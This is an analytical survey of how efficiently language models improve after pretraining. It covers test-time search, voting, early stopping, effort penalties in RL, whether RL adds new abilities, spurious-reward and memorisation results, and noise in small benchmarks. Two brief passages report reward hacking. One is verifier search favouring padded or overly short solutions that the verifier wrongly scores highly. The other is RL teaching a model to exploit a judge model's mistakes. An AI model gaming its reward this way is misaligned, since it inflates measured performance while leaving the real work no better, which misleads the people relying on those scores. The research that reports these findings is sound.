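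Finally, a lab can put its models' reasoning into the pretraining data of the next base model. Millidge credits much of Qwen3's lead to synthetic maths and code, which may be an example of this. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model scores 60.8% on the MATH test, while Qwen2.5's 14-billion-parameter base model scores 55.6%. The improvement is consistent with a benefit from reasoning data, but Alibaba also changed other parts of the training, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

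Distilling solutions that a model found through RL, and that a program then checked, could produce a lasting gain because they can contain reasoning that was never on the web. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation loses its advantage with enough compute, but their teacher models were trained only on ordinary web text, the same kind of text a student could learn from directly. Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation a strong explanation for recent efficiency gains, but points out that some estimates meant to exclude both still show very fast progress.

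## Is thinking at answer time becoming more efficient?

Longer answers account for much of the first reasoning models' gains, but they also take more compute. The compute needed at answer time to reach a fixed score seems to fall about threefold a year, close to the historical rate for pretraining. That estimate covers only the best-value open models, though, and it includes savings from smaller and sparser models as well as from shorter reasoning. Spending per problem at the frontier has risen over the same period because the best models are larger and produce longer reasoning.

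### Ways to use more compute on one question

A model can use extra compute to produce one long chain of thought, where later steps can build on and correct earlier ones. It can also make several separate attempts, from which one answer must be chosen. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. Best-of-N sampling generates N attempts and submits the one that a verifier scores highest. The verifier may be a set of software tests, a proof checker or a second model trained to judge solutions.

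Guided search applies the verifier to unfinished solutions, so less compute goes into continuing bad ones. In beam search, for example, the model might write 16 possible first steps. The verifier keeps the best four, the model continues each of those in four ways, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared these methods on 500 competition maths problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Beam search did much better than best-of-N when few attempts were allowed, but often did worse as the limit rose towards 256. More searching increasingly turned up solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, which writes a few steps further before scoring each option, generally did worst for a given amount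 of computation.

They also trained the model to revise its own answers. Revising in sequence did slightly better than making the same number of independent attempts, but it turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones, so a vote or a verifier still had to pick the final answer. Revision alone was the best method for easy questions, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts.

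Snell and colleagues chose the method according to each question's difficulty and matched best-of-N with up to four times less compute (16 attempts instead of 64 for search, and 64 instead of 256 for revision). But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each question and didn't count the compute those attempts used. To get the fourfold reduction in practice, a developer would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

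With total compute held equal, the small model with extra inference could beat a model 14 times larger on easy and medium questions. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and more pretraining was the better use of compute. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports that extra inference let a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on the MATH-500 test. It also found that the best strategy depends heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, so a saving measured in one setting may not carry over to others.

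### Diminishing returns from repeated attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how many more problems a model could solve if it simply made more attempts. With one attempt per problem, an open DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite. With 250 attempts it solved 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

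The returns diminish quickly, as a hypothetical test with four groups of problems of equal size shows. When each attempt has a known chance $p$ of success, pass@k is exactly $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
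| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Whole test | 15% | 44% | 68% | 91% | 100% |

Attempts 2 to 10 add an average of 3.2 points each to the score on the whole test. Attempts 11 to 100 add an average of 0.27 points each, and the next 900 add 0.025 each. The chance of failing every attempt at any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the easy problems are soon solved and the remaining progress must come from very hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that a small fraction of tasks with extremely low success rates is enough to produce the slow power law that researchers see on whole benchmarks.

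Most of this gain can disappear without a reliable way to pick out the correct attempt. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on maths problems, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts per problem to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the best score from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

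The accuracy of voting levels off because, with enough attempts, voting returns the model's most common answer. If a model answers the earlier prime-number problem with 77 in 30% of attempts and with 78 in 40%, more attempts make voting more likely to return the wrong answer, 78.

An imperfect verifier has a similar limit, which *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines. If a model is right 1% of the time, and the tests accept every correct solution but also 2% of the wrong ones, only 34% of the accepted solutions will be correct, however many the model generates.

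### One long attempt or ten short ones

Reasoning models now do much of this searching and checking within a single chain of thought, which seems to have made separate attempts less useful. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It compared one attempt given the whole token budget with ten attempts given a tenth each.

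Splitting the budget across ten attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 67% to 70% on the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. These gains are upper limits, because a question or task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts was correct. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting. Three of the newest did worse with ten attempts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, though the test used only 12 problems.

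*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, shows that little of the potential gain from repeated runs may remain without a perfect judge. Using the reference answer to pick the best of three GPT-5.6 Terra runs would have added 4.5 points. Combining the runs without the reference answer used three times the tokens and changed the score by −0.2 points with one method and +0.5 with another. Switching the model to high reasoning effort used 12% more tokens and also brought no clear gain.

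### Stopping early

Reasoning models use much of their compute on wrong answers. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora et al., 2025) found that 97% of the models it tested used more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that a model's confidence usually reaches a high, stable level early in a correct solution but keeps fluctuating in a wrong one. A simple length limit would be a crude response, because correct solutions to hard problems also need to be long.

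A model can use fewer tokens if it stops reasoning once its confidence in an answer is high. *ConCISE* (2025) describes models that keep checking an answer long after that point. Its method inserts a short phrase such as "So I'm" after each step, measures the model's confidence from the likely continuations, and ends the reasoning when that score passes 0.5. Confidence is low when the model first produces an answer and rises sharply after one check, so the model usually does some checking before the method stops it.

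DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced, instead abandons weak attempts during majority voting. It calculates the model's confidence at each token from the $k$ most likely candidates:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j)$$

If $k$ is 2 and the candidates have probabilities of 0.5 each, $C$ is 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, $C$ is 2.3, because the unlikely candidate contributes a large number. A high value therefore means that the model strongly favours one token.

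DeepConf averages this over a moving window of 2,048 tokens. It lets 16 attempts at each problem finish, uses the lowest window average from each to set a threshold, and cuts off any later attempt whose average falls below it. It then takes a vote among the surviving attempts' answers, weighted by confidence, and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the vote. The threshold is set so that 90% of the first 16 attempts would pass in the lenient version and only 10% in the strict version. The table compares both versions with ordinary voting over 512 attempts on four maths contests.

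| Model and test | Accuracy with ordinary voting | Lenient version: accuracy (tokens saved) | Strict version: accuracy (tokens saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (56%) | 97.9% (85%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% (59%) | 92.5% (78%) |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 63.6% (19%) | 64.5% (44%) |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% (37%) | 92.4% (56%) |
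| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (32%) | 92.0% (76%) |

The strict version loses accuracy when a model is confident about a wrong answer. The losses here are under a point, but when Fu and colleagues applied a similar strict filter to completed attempts, GPT-OSS-120B lost four points on HMMT.

These savings are large partly because voting over 512 attempts is so wasteful. GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.8% on AIME 2025 with one attempt. Strict DeepConf scored six points higher using 85% fewer tokens than voting, but that was still about 78 times as many as a single attempt, so most users would do better to run the model once.

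### Training a model to be brief

A developer can also build the saving into the model during RL by penalising attempts that are long or use a lot of compute. A badly chosen penalty can make the model less accurate. For example, a penalty for overlong answers lowered JustRL's AIME score by about five points. The right amount of thinking also depends on the question. When Prucs and colleagues switched OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from medium to high effort, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 57% to 80%, but its score on the easier MATH-500 stayed at about 95%.

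Many models therefore offer several effort levels. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the developers trained a separate specialist for each combination of subject and effort level, then merged them with on-policy distillation. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a simpler approach. Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, started from Kimi K3 and trained all the effort levels in one RL run, with the reward

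$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ is the penalty for effort level $e$.

Suppose a quick approach costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a thorough one costs $3 and succeeds 70% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1 per dollar, the quick approach has the higher average reward (0.50 against 0.40). With a penalty of 0.02, the thorough one does (0.64 against 0.58). At 0.05 they are equal, because the extra $2 raises the success rate by 0.10, or 0.05 per dollar.

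Cognition set each penalty to match this rate at the corresponding point on the base model's curve of performance against cost. The model therefore can't raise its reward just by becoming quicker or more thorough. It has to succeed more often at the same cost, or equally often at lower cost, which moves the whole curve.

On FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, SWE-2 at medium effort scored higher than the company's previous model, SWE-1.7, while taking 58% fewer steps and costing 81% less. The cost per step must have fallen by more than half, even though the new base model has almost three times as many parameters. Cognition also tripled the number of RL environments, so the penalty explains only part of the improvement. Kimi K3 is a fairer baseline for judging the training itself. SWE-2 scored 50.0% against K3's 44.2%, and Cognition reports that the whole curve improved.

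SWE-2's savings over its competitors depend on the test. On FrontierCode, it scored within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. On Terminal-Bench 4, it scored 27.3% against Fable 5.1's 55.8%, too low to be a cheaper substitute.

### Cheaper tokens, fewer tokens and harder tasks

The amount that someone spends on a problem is

$$\text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{token}} \times \frac{\text{price}}{\text{operation}}$$

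Faster chips and stronger competition lower the price of an operation. Smaller or sparser models need fewer operations per token, and better reasoning needs fewer tokens. All three changes make a given problem cheaper to solve, but harder problems take more tokens. Longer chains of reasoning also need more operations per token, because the model has to take account of all the earlier tokens when it produces a new one. In the models that Prucs and colleagues examined, the share of operations spent on earlier tokens grew from about 12% at 4,000 tokens to over half at 32,000, so doubling the length of a chain can more than double its cost.

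METR (2026) distinguishes the score a model reaches at fixed spending from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. The second measure would be enough if each new generation did everything more cheaply by the same factor. But it has no finite value for a task that an older model could not solve at any price, so it misses the progress made when a newer model solves that task.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices and token counts from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. They fitted a trend to the cost of running a whole benchmark, to account for newer models writing more tokens. They focused on best-value models, which no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for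 close to cost. They then divided the trend by the improvement in hardware, about 1.4× a year.

| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Best-value open models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Best-value open models, after hardware | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |
| All open models, after hardware | 0.85× (0.4× to 1.7×) | 1.9× (1.0× to 3.6×) |

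The brackets give 90% intervals. The figure of about 3× a year comes from the third row, but it depends heavily on the choice of models. When every open model is included, as in the fourth row, the cost of a given GPQA score did not clearly fall. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the additional models had different goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but keeping only models that improved on score or price could also make the trend look faster than it was. The rate also varies with the score. Before any adjustment, costs fell 31× a year at the highest GPQA scores and 1.7× at the lowest.

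*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the 3.2× rate is close to the rate for pretraining and treats the two as agreeing. But they are not really independent, because better pretraining also reduces the compute needed at answer time. By the usual rule of thumb, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. If better pretraining cuts the compute needed for a given ability by 2.7× a year, the model can be about 1.6× smaller each year, and each token takes 1.6× fewer operations. Of the 3.2×, that leaves roughly 2× a year for distillation, sparser designs, better serving software and shorter reasoning combined.

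Prucs and colleagues measured compute instead of price, estimating the operations that 19 open models used on five maths and science tests. They divided each model's average accuracy by the logarithm of its average operations per question, and found that this score generally rose with release date from mid-2023 to mid-2025. The rise mostly reflects better accuracy and can't be converted into a yearly reduction in compute, because the score barely responds to compute. For example, a model with 60% accuracy at $10^{15}$ operations per question scores 4.0. Cutting its compute tenfold would raise the score to 4.3, while adding ten percentage points of accuracy would raise it to 4.7.

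The best 2026 evidence on token counts alone comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who compared successive generations of models on the same benchmarks. Newer models needed significantly fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, including the software and cybersecurity tests, but showed no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The results were similar when the comparison included only tasks that every model could solve. Newer models also solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on five they were more reliable on the tasks they could solve. Token efficiency is improving, but it accounts for less of the recent progress than the ability to solve new tasks.

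AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even when comparing only the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, frontier models went from reliably completing cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours to completing ones that take about 14.

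Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year, while the cost of matching an older score fell. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from higher spending. Among best-value models, holding cost fixed lowers the estimated pace of improvement by 48% on GPQA Diamond, but by only 15% on Mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, where the sample is very small.

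Rising costs per task also affect training, since RL consists largely of generating attempts. A 3× yearly saving would make it much cheaper to repeat last year's RL run on the same problems. But if this year's problems need ten times as many tokens per attempt, a developer who moves on to them will still pay about three times as much for each attempt.

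## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

RL can reward only the attempts that a model generates, so it can't reward a solution that the model never finds. Some researchers therefore think it only makes a base model more likely to give correct answers that it already produces occasionally. If so, better training recipes can bring out those answers with less compute, but the gains end once the model gives them reliably, and further progress requires a better base model. If RL can also build skills that the base model lacked, its gains can continue beyond that point. There is good evidence that it can do both. But it builds new skills only when at least some attempts earn a reward, so progress also depends on the supply of suitable tasks.

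### When the base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested which problems models could solve at all when given many attempts at each. It compared base models (mainly Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B) with their RL-trained versions on maths, programming and visual reasoning.

The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

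For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. RL then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 51% |
| 256 | 96% | 61% |

The model learns little from the second problem during RL, because all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups. Meanwhile, training on the first problem makes the model's answers less varied, which can remove the rare approach that solved the second.

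Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | One attempt, training problems | One attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, the model made most of its gain on new problems and lost less than a point at 256 attempts. After that, it mainly got better at the training problems. By the end it had seen each of them about 29 times, so training too long on a small set may explain some of the later decline.

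The run also generated only about 230 attempts at each training problem, fewer than the test allowed. If the base model couldn't find a solution in 256 attempts, RL would seldom have produced one to reward. A larger run might find some of these solutions.

Even if RL only brings out existing abilities, it could still improve models a lot. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and the resulting models solved between 24% and 28% of the new problems on the first attempt. The base model solved 69% of them within 256 attempts. Closing half of that gap would be a large improvement and would not require any new abilities.

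### Could the base model be guessing?

A model can reach the right answer by luck if it has enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses on AIME 2024. They removed the problems that the model occasionally answered correctly without working, which left 18 of 30, and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model to four of six. The base models also overtook the RL-trained ones on coding tests, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every check. Guessing probably inflates the base models' maths scores a little, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

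### Skills that the base model lacked

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, the long RL run on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does poorly, in this case two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. RL has more to teach on unusual puzzles than on contest maths, because the base model has probably seen the standard methods of contest maths many times.

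Training on a large mixture of tasks makes it hard to tell why a model learned any one of them, so Sun and colleagues designed a more controlled test. They invented a programming language that no model could have seen for Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns they carry. On one family of problems in this language, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each problem.

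The model learned nothing from ordinary GRPO because every attempt got a reward of zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps, the model still wrote a fully correct program less than 1% of the time, but that was often enough for them to return to the all-or-nothing reward. The model barely improved for roughly 450 more steps, then its success rate rose sharply until it solved essentially the whole family of problems.

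At 768 attempts per step, the flat stretch took about 350,000 attempts. Anyone who fitted a curve to it would have predicted a performance ceiling close to zero.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that researchers disagree partly because they start from different base models. Her experiments use two operations on a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations, including at least one of each.

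Qu first trained small models on each operation separately until they could perform either one almost perfectly. She also trained some versions on worked examples that combined the two. She then gave every version the same RL training.

| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 before → after RL | pass@64 before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
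| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |

Without examples that combined the two operations, the Qwen model learned nothing from RL, even though it knew both. Gemma also failed every test problem before RL, but according to its logs it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes seem to have been enough for it to learn from. With 100 combined examples, RL substantially raised Qwen's score at 64 attempts as well as at one, so it did more than increase the frequency of solutions Qwen already produced often.

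In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL similarly extended a model's skill from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only when fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. An earlier study by Yuan and colleagues found that RL could teach a model to combine skills without such examples. Gemma's result suggests how both findings could be right, since a model without the examples may still produce the combination by chance often enough to learn it.

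A small set of solutions from a teacher can supply the first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models for three rounds each. In each round they sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, and then ran GRPO. The models' pass@256 scores rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered them by 0.5.

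This approach may take a lot of compute. Sorting can take up to 768 attempts per problem in each round, more than three times as many as in Yue and colleagues' whole training run. The approach also needs a teacher, as Zhang's GPT-2 experiment did.

RL may add more to larger models. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. They report that training first widened the range of problems it could solve, and then made it more reliable within that range. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) had a score that, when allowed many attempts per problem, fell sharply during the first 160 steps and then slowly rose. The two runs differ in several ways besides size, but results from small models, such as Yue and colleagues', may understate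 what RL can add to frontier models.

### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

The strongest evidence that RL can bring out existing abilities comes from training with rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured how far its MATH-500 score rose from 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
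|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But when Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly had no effect or made the models worse.

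One reason seems to be that Qwen2.5-Math had learned in pretraining to write Python code in its answers. It did so 65% of the time, even though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the rest. RL with random and other flawed rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or higher. With correct rewards, the share also jumped at first, but then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same opening more than halved the score of a Llama model.

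It is harder to explain how random rewards can strengthen a habit, since they go to good and bad answers equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits rare tokens more than likely ones and so favours established habits.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved more with clipping switched off. Random rewards also improved QwQ-32B and a Llama model distilled from R1. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a model that already gets most attempts right, and are more likely to improve it.

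Another explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems on a test released after the model. When the researchers trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains, and these went beyond what the base model could do.

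In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the trained model's recall of memorised answers to a few middle layers. They could strengthen or weaken this recall by adjusting particular neurons in those layers. They found no such mechanism in Llama or OLMo.

Memorisation therefore explains much of the effect on MATH-500, though probably not all of it. The distilled Llama model doesn't rule out memorisation, because both its base model and its teacher show signs of having been trained on the test. But the Python instruction also helped Qwen without any training, so part of the gain may come simply from choosing a better method.

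### Recipes tested on one family of models

These results complicate estimates of RL efficiency, because many of the open recipes in earlier sections started from Qwen2.5 and reported scores on AIME 2024. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B could complete 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems word for word, but none from AIME 2025. Comparing two recipes that start from the same model is safer than relying on either score alone, because both can draw on the same memorised answers. But one recipe may still look more efficient because it brings out those answers sooner.

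Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that need few or no labelled problems. Both worked well on Qwen models but rarely on others. An efficiency gain measured only on Qwen may therefore come from bringing out Qwen's habits, and could disappear on a model that lacks them.

Poor baselines can also make the gains from RL look larger than they are. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain came from adapting to a chat format that had lowered its starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a good prompt, which requires no further training.

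If much of the early gain came from favouring some of the base model's existing behaviours over others, ReasonMaxxer's result is less surprising. A few hundred of the model's own solutions might be enough to train it to favour the right ones. A developer can make that kind of saving only once per base model.

### Running out of suitable problems

RL also needs a steady supply of problems with reliable checks, because a model learns nothing from the ones it already solves every time.

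Developers can make more training problems by joining existing ones together. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the answer to one problem becomes a quantity in the next, so an automatic check still works. A set of 50,000 problems could in principle give 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Training on pairs also helped with chains of three problems. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these chains was 69% after this training, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 78% compared with 58%.

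Joining problems doesn't necessarily save compute, though. Suppose a model solves each problem 95% of the time. Only a third of groups of eight attempts then contain a failure to learn from. If the model has to solve ten such problems in a row, its success rate falls to about 60% and nearly every group becomes useful, but each attempt is ten times as long. Training on the problems separately would produce a larger number of useful groups per token. The benefit of joining them has to come from learning to carry results from one step to the next, or from having more problems to train on.

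New problems can also cost more than the compute used on them. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero work out to about 61 cents of compute for each set of 16 attempts at a question. Tan and colleagues found that a smaller model could train on each problem 25 times with little harm. Using a problem 25 times at 61 cents each would take about $15 of compute, which wouldn't pay for much of an expert's time. Long agent tasks use far more compute per attempt, but someone also has to build the software environment they run in.

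Public figures on this spending are scarce, and Millidge's revenue figures for Scale AI and Surge AI cover many kinds of training data. Cognition tripled its number of RL environments for SWE-2, so in 2026 at least one developer still expected more environments to help. If tasks account for much of the total cost, a recipe that halves the compute for RL will reduce that total by much less than half.

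### From maths and code to other work

Developers would need fewer new tasks if skills carried over from one area to another, but so far they seem to carry over only partly. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL taught models individual maths skills, but the models usually failed when a problem required combining two of those skills. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy.

Sun and colleagues got better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models trained separately on rotating containers and rotating objects could solve some problems that involved both, but they still struggled when a problem called for a different approach. Training directly on combined tasks may work better. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that it also improves the individual skills, while training on those skills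 may not be enough for the combined task.

Transfer between subjects is also uneven. Tan and colleagues' maths training did little to improve results in code and science, and Epoch AI found that the first reasoning models did better at some creative tasks but not others. Developers don't disclose everything they trained these models on, so even those gains may not have come from training on maths and code.

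When a program can't check the work, developers need another source of reward. Rewarding the model's most common answer worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math, but it was less dependable in other model families, and it can't be used for essays or business plans, where no two answers match. A second model can score such work, but training may then teach the first model to exploit the second's mistakes. Snell and colleagues found a similar problem when they searched too long against a verifier. RL makes it worse because it changes the model to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly, so extra compute can raise the measured reward without improving the work.

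## Why is the rate of post-training progress so hard to measure?

Estimates so far are compatible with anything from no post-training progress to about 19× a year. Part of that range comes from small tests and careless comparisons, which researchers know how to fix. Developers' secrecy about compute is a harder problem to solve. And sometimes no number can express the progress, because no amount of compute would bring an old method up to a new one's score.

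### Thirty questions

AIME has only 30 questions. If a model answers each of $n$ questions once and has an average chance $p$ of being right, the standard error of its score is about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a model answers 50% of 30 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 9.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%. If two such models are tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 12.9 points, so even a 20-point lead could be due to chance.

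Errors of this size can swamp an efficiency estimate. On one of the RL curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted, going from 45% to 54% takes twice the compute. A nine-point gain by chance could therefore be mistaken for a twofold efficiency gain, which over 21 weeks annualises to about 5.6×.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They ran nine models 20 times each on three maths tests, changing only the random seed, which affects the tokens the model samples. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The top of that range may be the gap between the best and worst runs, since sampling alone should give a standard deviation of at most about 9 points on a 30-question test. In their main results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points.

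Evaluation settings matter as much as seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs usually changed scores by only 1 or 2 points, but one 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.2% on one and 17.7% on the other. Models trained to follow instructions also did worse without the chat format they had learned.

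Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, settings tuned for each model, and identical hardware and software. Averaging ten runs greatly reduces sampling noise. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so a ten-run average has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling. The formula gives 8.3 points at that score because it also counts the variation due to which questions were on the test. That variation is about 7 points, and more runs don't reduce it. Testing two models on the same questions removes some of it from the comparison, since an easy test helps both. Reaching a standard error of 1 point at 50% accuracy would take 2,500 questions.

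Repeating the test also doesn't show whether repeating the training would produce an equally good model. Khatri and colleagues repeated a run to measure this, but few developers can afford to, so most published recipes are based on a single run.

### Baselines that were too low

Some claimed gains disappeared when other researchers retested the models. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated several RL-trained versions of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging each version's results over ten runs.

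| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the new evaluation found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR clearly improved on every test. This judgment may be slightly too harsh on some of the other models. STILL-3, for example, gained 6 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, though it gained less than 2 points on AIME 2025.

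Chandak and colleagues reviewed seven popular RL papers and found that most had understated how good the model was before RL. *Spurious Rewards*, for example, reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Against the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the model rewarded only for its answer format scores slightly below where it started. A better evaluation might have raised the scores after RL too, so this comparison could understate the gains. To settle such questions, Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish their trained models and every answer those models gave.

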